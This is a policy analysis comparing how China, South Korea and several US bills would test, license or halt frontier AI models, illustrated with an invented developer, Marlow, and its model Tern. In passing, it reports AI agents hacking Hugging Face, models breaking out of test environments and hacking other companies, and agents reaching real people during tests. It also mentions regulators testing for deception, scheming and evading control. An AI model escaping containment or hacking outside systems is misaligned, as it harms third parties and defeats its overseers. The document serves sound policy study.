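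Developers write the test questions, update them at least monthly and test samples of them:

| Test | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

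The third test prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that avoids all questions about Chinese history should fail.

A 90% pass mark is lenient, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The test is applied to the model's output before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers. But the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. The question bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism and extremism, and a model that answered all 50 badly and the other 1,950 well would score 97.5%. That model would meet the standard, though an official reading the results would probably object.

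The standard is formally a recommendation, though Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for filing in practice. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft, that developers could hire an outside agency for the tests but almost none did. The draft did not require anyone to try to jailbreak the model. But provincial officials often asked for better results than the draft required, and NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised its customers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

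### The regulator's own tests

Officials also test the service themselves. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process described it in interviews from April to June 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The company sets up test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office, and officials, or agencies working for them, test the model before launch. If the testers dislike its behaviour, the company retrains it and they test it again.

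The CAC has not said what it asks in these tests. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that many questions concern politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that passing took months of trial and error. These accounts are about two years old, but Pi and colleagues still describe repeated rounds of consultation and testing in 2026. They also note that the process has no explicit legal basis.

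A service that does not pass gets no filing number yet. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really "fail", because it can always adjust its model and try again. But for a start-up with limited cash, a few more months of adjusting and retrying could amount to a ban.

Specialists disagree about whether this is a licence. The Measures suggest that it isn't, since Article 17 borrows its filing procedure from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launching a service. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's reading fits the later evidence better. Pi and colleagues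 call the system "pre-market approval" and report that a company without a filing may be unable to launch. Some app stores now ask for the filing number before they list an app.

The regulator keeps its powers after a service launches. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. Under Article 21, authorities can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking them.

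The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign that it reported on in July. That is several times the number of filed and registered services, so many products probably reach the public without filing or registration.

### What the public can see

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

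The CAC publishes the names of services that pass, and apps must display the name and number of the model they use. It does not publish the questions officials asked, the test results or the names of companies still trying to pass. By contrast, the British institute publishes detailed results for a few models but no full list of the models it has tested.

The number of filings also limits how thorough the tests can be. In September and October 2026 alone, 133 services completed the national filing, about four times the number of models UK AISI had tested by April. A province can put a few hundred questions to each chatbot at that pace, but it can't run an agent task as demanding as Zero Energy. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up.

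### Frontier risks remain mostly a matter of guidance

A model that gave bomb-making instructions would presumably fail the Chinese tests for producing prohibited content. But the standard does not require anyone to measure whether a model could break into a company's network or evade its developer's control. A technical document of February 2024 told developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. According to Bit Wise, that passage was removed from the draft national standard three months later. The final version has no equivalent.

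Official guidance has since paid more attention to these risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in a standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, produced the latest such document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the CAC's guidance. The framework's preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could outrun human prediction and control, and an appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

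The framework is not binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. It could therefore influence filings without a change in the law, much as the recommended standard already does.

Some testing has begun outside the filing system. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the academy works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. This testing is closer to CAISI's agreements than to the CAC's tests, because a company does not appear to need a good result to launch.

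China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute plays an even smaller part in testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. The CAC does get access to models before release, but it uses that access mainly to check their output on political topics.

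New laws could change this, but so far they are general. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes a revised article of the Cybersecurity Law that directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not specify a test. The paper also describes a policy document on AI agents, under which regulators may require filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) notes that China has not yet enacted a comprehensive AI law.

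*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that Chinese regulators already have the legal authority and capacity to enforce rules on catastrophic risks, because they enforce much more onerous rules on content. The claim about authority is persuasive, because Article 17 refers to "relevant state provisions" on security assessments, and the CAC could probably add a hacking test by changing those provisions or the standard. It is less clear that regulators have the capacity, since people who can spot a forbidden opinion cannot necessarily judge an attack on a network. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, says that China urgently needs regular specialist testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are easier to test than loss of control.

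### South Korea's duties above 10^26 operations

South Korea's parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That claim is hard to defend, since the EU's duties for models with systemic risk already applied.

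The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which depend on where a system operates, and for labelling generated content. The safety duties in Article 32 apply to "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry's notice on the decree set the threshold at a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's presumption threshold, and the government chose it partly because American rules had used the same figure. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed rather than the total computation used in training.

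Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* contradicts these accounts, stating that the decree the president signed on 21 January left out the safety provisions in the drafts. This claim is probably wrong, because Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, had reported four weeks earlier that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and lawyers writing after the decree took effect still describe safety requirements for frontier models.

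A company above the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry. The company does the assessment itself, and no official has to test the model or approve its launch.

Tern's total passes 10^26 only with the further training over the summer. That training counts because the threshold is cumulative, so Tern would become a high-performance model before its October launch. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so the duties probably would not apply if Marlow only ever used Tern internally.

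### The Korean institute and the ministry's powers

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. Article 12 of the Act now gives it a basis in law, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. Its tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods, working with foreign counterparts and supporting the safety duties in Article 32. However, Article 12 permits but does not require the minister to operate such an institute. It also gives the institute no right of access to anyone's model, so a company could refuse a request from the institute without breaking the article.

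The ministry has the compulsory powers. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, it can demand data, investigate on site, order corrections and suspend a service it considers a safety threat. These powers have applied since January 2026, though the ministry has promised to enforce the Act flexibly.

Fines are on hold until 22 January 2027. After that they can reach 30 million won per violation, or roughly $20,000, for failures such as ignoring a corrective order or not appointing a representative in South Korea. These fines are far smaller than the EU's and too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so the ministry's main leverage is its power to suspend a service.

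Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, has less legal backing than the Korean one. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and coordinates work on AI safety across ministries and research organisations. It publishes guides on evaluating AI systems and attacking them in tests, and works with other countries' institutes. It cannot require a company to hand over a model or change one. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no fines for developers that ignore official advice.

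### Many light checks or a few heavy duties

The Chinese and South Korean rules could both miss a dangerous model, for nearly opposite reasons. Suppose a small company distils a strong hacking model from a larger one, using far less than 10^26 operations, and puts it online as a coding assistant. In China the assistant would need a filing, so officials would have a chance to stop it, but they would probably test it with questions about history and politics. In South Korea the model would fall below the threshold, and nobody would have to assess whether it could break into a network. Tern is above the Korean threshold, so Marlow would have to assess that danger, but it would also judge its own results.

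The Chinese system has one practical advantage for a government that wants to test frontier models, because companies there already expect to open a test account for officials and wait for an answer before they launch. But officials spend much of their time on services that could do little harm, and the process delays every developer.

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was considering sorting models by risk, so that only a smaller, high-risk group would undergo the thorough process. That would free up staff, but it would help with frontier risks only if the CAC also changed its test questions. South Korea's threshold already covers only a few models, so it could instead add a mandatory test of those models by its institute. The institute already has the task of supporting Article 32 but has no right to see the models.

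## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers under a federal official

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire outside organisations to check how they manage catastrophic risks. A federal official would license these independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the commerce secretary could halt a model in an emergency. The government would not have to test any model itself. The bill falls between South Korea's approach, which lets developers assess their own models, and China's, in which officials test services directly.

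### From the June draft to the November update

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June 2026. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the parts about the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

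The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft and the text of the July bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), differ on several important points:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed IVO? | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only "very large" developers |
| Who licenses IVOs? | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
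| Money for the overseer | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum; one fee, which covers only the cost of registering developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No protection |
| State laws | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

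The June draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law, using text from the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill does not mention CAISI.

Dropping the whistleblower section weakens the rest of the bill, because an outside verifier often depends on employees to tell it what the company has left out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but does not stop a company from firing an employee for doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report a violation. This is true of violations that involve no incident, such as misleading a verifier.

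LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Until that text appears, the July bill is the only version with legal wording. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so the update may matter mainly as a starting point for the next Congress.

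### Three sizes of developer

The July bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the main run. Its duties then grow with the size of the company. A larger developer also has all the duties of the smaller ones:

| Tier in the July bill | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
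| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO |

Suppose that Marlow, the invented company, takes in $2 billion a year and has spent $9 billion on AI over three years. Its three-year revenue of $6 billion is enough for the top tier, but its spending is $1 billion short, so it is only a large developer and does not need an IVO. It needs a yearly audit by an outside firm, which checks whether Marlow follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework can pass this audit just by following it. An IVO would also have to judge whether the framework is any good, which is much harder.

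The Under Secretary can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them, so only Congress could extend the Act to a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

### Getting and losing a licence

The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after it becomes law to write the licensing rules. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend corrections and check that developers make them, and who will do the work. Expert panels can advise on whether to license it.

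The Under Secretary must make two findings before issuing a licence. The first is that the applicant has demonstrated its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill does not define this phrase, but it requires rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding sources, and self-audits of staff and leadership. The bill is stricter about the yearly audit, where it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the result. It leaves such rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

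The second finding is that the plan can ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the IVO assesses. The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

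This standard requires a verifier to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which no capability test can do. Two honest IVOs could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its risks are acceptable. Suppose an IVO expects Marlow's model, Tern, to bring benefits worth $3 billion, and estimates a 1% chance of an incident that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading Tern passes, though many people would not accept that risk. The bill also does not specify whether Marlow's own profits count as benefits.

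The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, among other things, the IVO's plan was misleading, the IVO has lost its independence, its methods are obsolete, or the models it verified turn out not to meet the standard. In the last case, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to record problems in writing.

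### What sets off an assessment

The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, whichever is later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the first licence at the end of that year, developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report could arrive as late as mid-2029. If no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

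Once hired, the IVO assesses the developer continuously and reports at least every six months. If the IVO learns something that overturns its earlier conclusions, such as a new capability in a model, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an earlier finding or after a safety incident.

Launching a model does not trigger an assessment. If Marlow qualified as very large and its IVO reported in July, it could launch Tern in October and receive the IVO's assessment of it in January. Marlow would have to publish its own risk assessments by launch day, but it would not need anyone to agree with them first. The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, by contrast, would make government testing or approval a condition of release.

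The July bill also covers internal use, where the EU's AI Act is weakest. The IVO would have to consider the risks from Marlow's engineers using Tern in August, two months before anyone outside the company could buy it.

The IVO is entitled to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else it reasonably needs. This clause does not mention model weights, but its wording probably covers them. The bill does not require the IVO to run its own tests on any particular model, so an IVO could base much of its report on Marlow's test results if its approved plan allowed this.

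### Who sees the reports

An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Marlow could not keep a bad one from the Under Secretary. Marlow then has 14 days to describe the corrections it has made or intends to make, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Marlow must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish the report, with redactions, on its website.

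Marlow chooses the redactions. It can remove trade secrets, details of its security and safeguards, personal information, and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why. If the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks Marlow has redacted too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redactions. The bill exempts the full report from freedom of information requests.

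State attorneys general can opt in to receive the IVOs' reports and referrals. It is not entirely clear whether they get the full reports, because one subsection entitles them to the reports themselves, another gives them redacted copies, and a third reserves access to unredacted material on request for two federal officials. State attorneys general can also sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million a day, though a federal lawsuit over the same breach takes priority. These powers partly compensate states for the laws the bill would override. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary names three of those laws, from California, New York and Illinois.

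The penalties cover failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or missing a report, but they do not clearly cover ignoring its advice. If the IVO tells Marlow to strengthen Tern's safeguards, Marlow must describe its response, but no section requires it to make the change. The licensing rules must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and the Under Secretary might use them to require such changes. Otherwise, Marlow could publish a report calling its corrections inadequate and keep selling Tern, unless the danger justified an emergency order.

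### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the July bill gives the power to halt a model to the commerce secretary, not the Under Secretary. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but does not need the official's agreement. An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending, must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

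The first step is a provisional order, which can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait.

Suppose the secretary serves Marlow with a provisional order on 1 October. Marlow has until 11 October to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The secretary, or an official the secretary picks, runs the hearing. If Marlow applies on the last day, the decision is due by 10 November. The provisional order lapses on 15 November, so the secretary then has five days to replace it with a final order.

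A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Disobeying either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience can bring up to ten years in prison.

Marlow can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the judge decides whether the secretary had a reasoned basis for it, not whether the secretary was right. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. No court can review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse, Marlow may lose its product for 45 days without any court examining the evidence.

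The controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which would have been well within the time limit for a provisional order. The July bill does add protections that Anthropic lacked, since the secretary must describe the danger, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. However, the secretary has to publish only final orders, not provisional ones.

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose, but a commerce secretary could still use them by giving another reason. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary could argue that this risk falls outside section 8.

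An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded Tern's weights.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

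Like the July bill, the draft sets the threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The government could block a model only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July bill's list also includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

The larger difference is who decides whether to halt a model. Under the July bill, the secretary orders a halt and the developer goes to court afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking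 the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Critics also objected to the evaluators because they could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Bullock does not oppose AI legislation in general, and has called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, as the July bill would, and would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are today.

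Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, says the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the July bill.

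Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved early, since it lost two products in June because of a letter from the commerce secretary. But its draft overcorrects, because even when a risk is imminent, the government would have to persuade a judge about a technical question while the model is still running, and the judge would not have to give weight to the views of the people who tested it. A better response would be to keep the July bill's provisional orders and let a developer challenge one in court within days.

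### Can developers hire their own inspectors?

The main argument for private verifiers is that the government does not have enough people to do the work. CAISI is tiny, and UK AISI took about three years to build a technical team of just over a hundred. Private organisations can pay more and hire faster than a ministry, and the July bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. Developers pay for the testing, so it does not depend on annual funding from Congress.

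Licensing verifiers does not increase the supply of experts, however. The Under Secretary would face the same difficulty as the European Commission does in hiring outside experts. A strict independence test would exclude some of the best candidates, but a loose one would allow consultancies with close ties to their clients to be licensed. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would decide how strict to make the test, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

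The developers' power to choose their IVO is a more serious problem than their paying for it. Few companies will be very large, so an IVO will depend heavily on each client. If six developers shared three IVOs equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. The July bill does not stop a developer from changing IVOs after a critical report, or require it to explain the change. Bullock's warning about Anthropic's draft therefore applies to the July bill too, though licensing limits how lax an IVO can become.

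That limit depends on the Under Secretary noticing that an IVO is careless. Disasters are rare even when safety is poor. If a careless IVO let its client run a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in five years. Lawsuits will not help much either, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it leaves the licence as the main thing a careless IVO stands to lose.

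The Under Secretary needs staff who can tell a careful assessment from a careless one, and sometimes repeat an assessment, to revoke a licence on good grounds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, predicts that the July bill will produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". The bill's funding provisions support that prediction. Private verifiers can reduce how much testing the government has to do, but it still needs its own testers, and the July bill provides less for them than the June draft did.

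The July bill already contains part of a remedy. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do this, but the bill does not specify who would choose or pay that IVO. If the Under Secretary chose it and a levy on all very large developers paid for it, every IVO would know that a competitor might recheck its work. Developers would keep their regular verifiers, but those verifiers would run a much greater risk if they went easy on them.

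## Bills that would make government testing or approval a condition of release

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Marlow could launch its model Tern before anyone outside the company had tested it. Four other American proposals would make the launch depend on a government test or decision. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest in September 2025. Drafts of the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act came out in the same week of December 2026. The fourth proposal is a policy paper by OpenAI.

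| Proposal | Who tests | What the developer needs before release | Can the government block a model over a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | To be taking part in the testing programme | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | A test, and compliance with federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Government approval | Yes |
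| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | A test, unless CAISI misses its deadline | No |

### Hawley and Blumenthal: tests at the Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which does national security research and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The department would have to start the programme within 90 days of the bill's passage. UK AISI spent five months building just the Zero Energy network, so the department would probably have to borrow most of its first tests from other evaluators.

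The bill covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Every developer of a covered model must take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture. The European Commission can demand similar access, but it chooses which developers to investigate.

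The department would attack each model with jailbreaks at least as good as those it expects from real attackers, and arrange outside assessments where it could. It would look for signs of loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and economic competition. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a network, but it is much harder to see how they would measure its effect on competition before anyone has used it.

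No developer could release a covered model, even as a free download, without complying with the programme. Accounts differ on whether the model also has to pass. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban that lasts until the model meets the bill's safety criteria. Biometric Update describes one that lasts only until the developer cooperates. This is probably the better reading, because the purposes clause, in the text published as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is about giving Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight, which sounds more like a research programme than a licence. If the department found that Tern could break into a power company's network, it would send Marlow a formal risk report, but Marlow could apparently still release Tern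 if it had cooperated.

A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would probably not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update thinks the penalty would. Marlow takes in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than a fifth of its revenue.

The sponsors want testing to come before permanent rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan based on the test results. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the plan would include recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and proposals to monitor AI hardware automatically. The department would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing first makes sense for a young science, but for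 at least the first year nobody could use the Act to stop a model because of its test results.

The most unusual clause requires the department to draft options for government control, including nationalisation, if the tests suggest that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is likely to arise. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to civilisation, welcomes the clause as a sign that the senators take the subject seriously in its analysis *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

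Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who argues that testing before release is important but that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents.

### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside the companies

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the bill as stronger than both the MONITOR Act and the updated FRONTIER Act.

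Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test frontier models before internal deployment as well as before release, which would close a gap that the EU's AI Act leaves open. Marlow's engineers could not use Tern in August until the evaluators had tested it, and Marlow would need another test before the October launch if Tern had changed much since the first. The evaluators would already be at Marlow when the training run ended in May, so they could begin with the base model without waiting for the company to offer them something to test.

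A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could separately block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That power matters because a standard covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so Tern might meet every requirement and still do something alarming in a test.

The draft would also let CAISI limit the speed of development, which none of the other three proposals is known to restrict directly. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

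A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to check. If CAISI capped the computing power for Marlow's next training run, it could compare the cap with the company's records. A limit on capability growth needs a scale for measuring it, and most tests make poor scales. A model that goes from 50% to 95% on a test has clearly improved, but its successor can gain at most five more points however much better it is.

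In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties for violations, but don't give amounts. They also promise emergency powers over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Tern escaped from a test and damaged another company's systems, that company could sue Marlow even if nobody at Marlow had intended the damage.

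Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy says, more mildly, that developers should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". Maloy's argument is a good one for testing before release, but it gives less support to requiring it before internal use, since the model may never go into wide use. The July incidents at UK AISI support that stricter rule better, because the agents reached real people during a test.

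The draft's main weakness is how long most of it would take to start. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators' tests would become compulsory around September 2028. Models can change a great deal in much less time. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had opposite results on Zero Energy, are only about four months apart.

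CAISI needs time to write standards and hire people. But during those 18 months the secretary could halt a model even though no federal standard existed to measure it against and perhaps no government evaluator had examined it. Anthropic was in much the same position when it received the letter about Fable 5. Starting the tests sooner, under provisional standards, would make the emergency power fairer and more useful.

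### The MONITOR Act: approval based on private tests

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, but IVOs would evaluate the models.

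Schiff (2026) had argued for such a law in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Several AI companies had proposed letting independent monitors work inside them, and Schiff wanted Congress to require this of every AI company. He compared AI to social media, where Congress had let companies regulate themselves and, in his view, failed.

IVOs would matter more under licensing than under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. If Marlow's IVO called Tern's safeguards too weak, a licensing regulator could refuse approval until Marlow strengthened them, whereas the July text would probably let Marlow keep selling Tern. But a licence doesn't make the IVO more careful, and if the IVO misses a danger, the official who relies on its report will probably miss it too.

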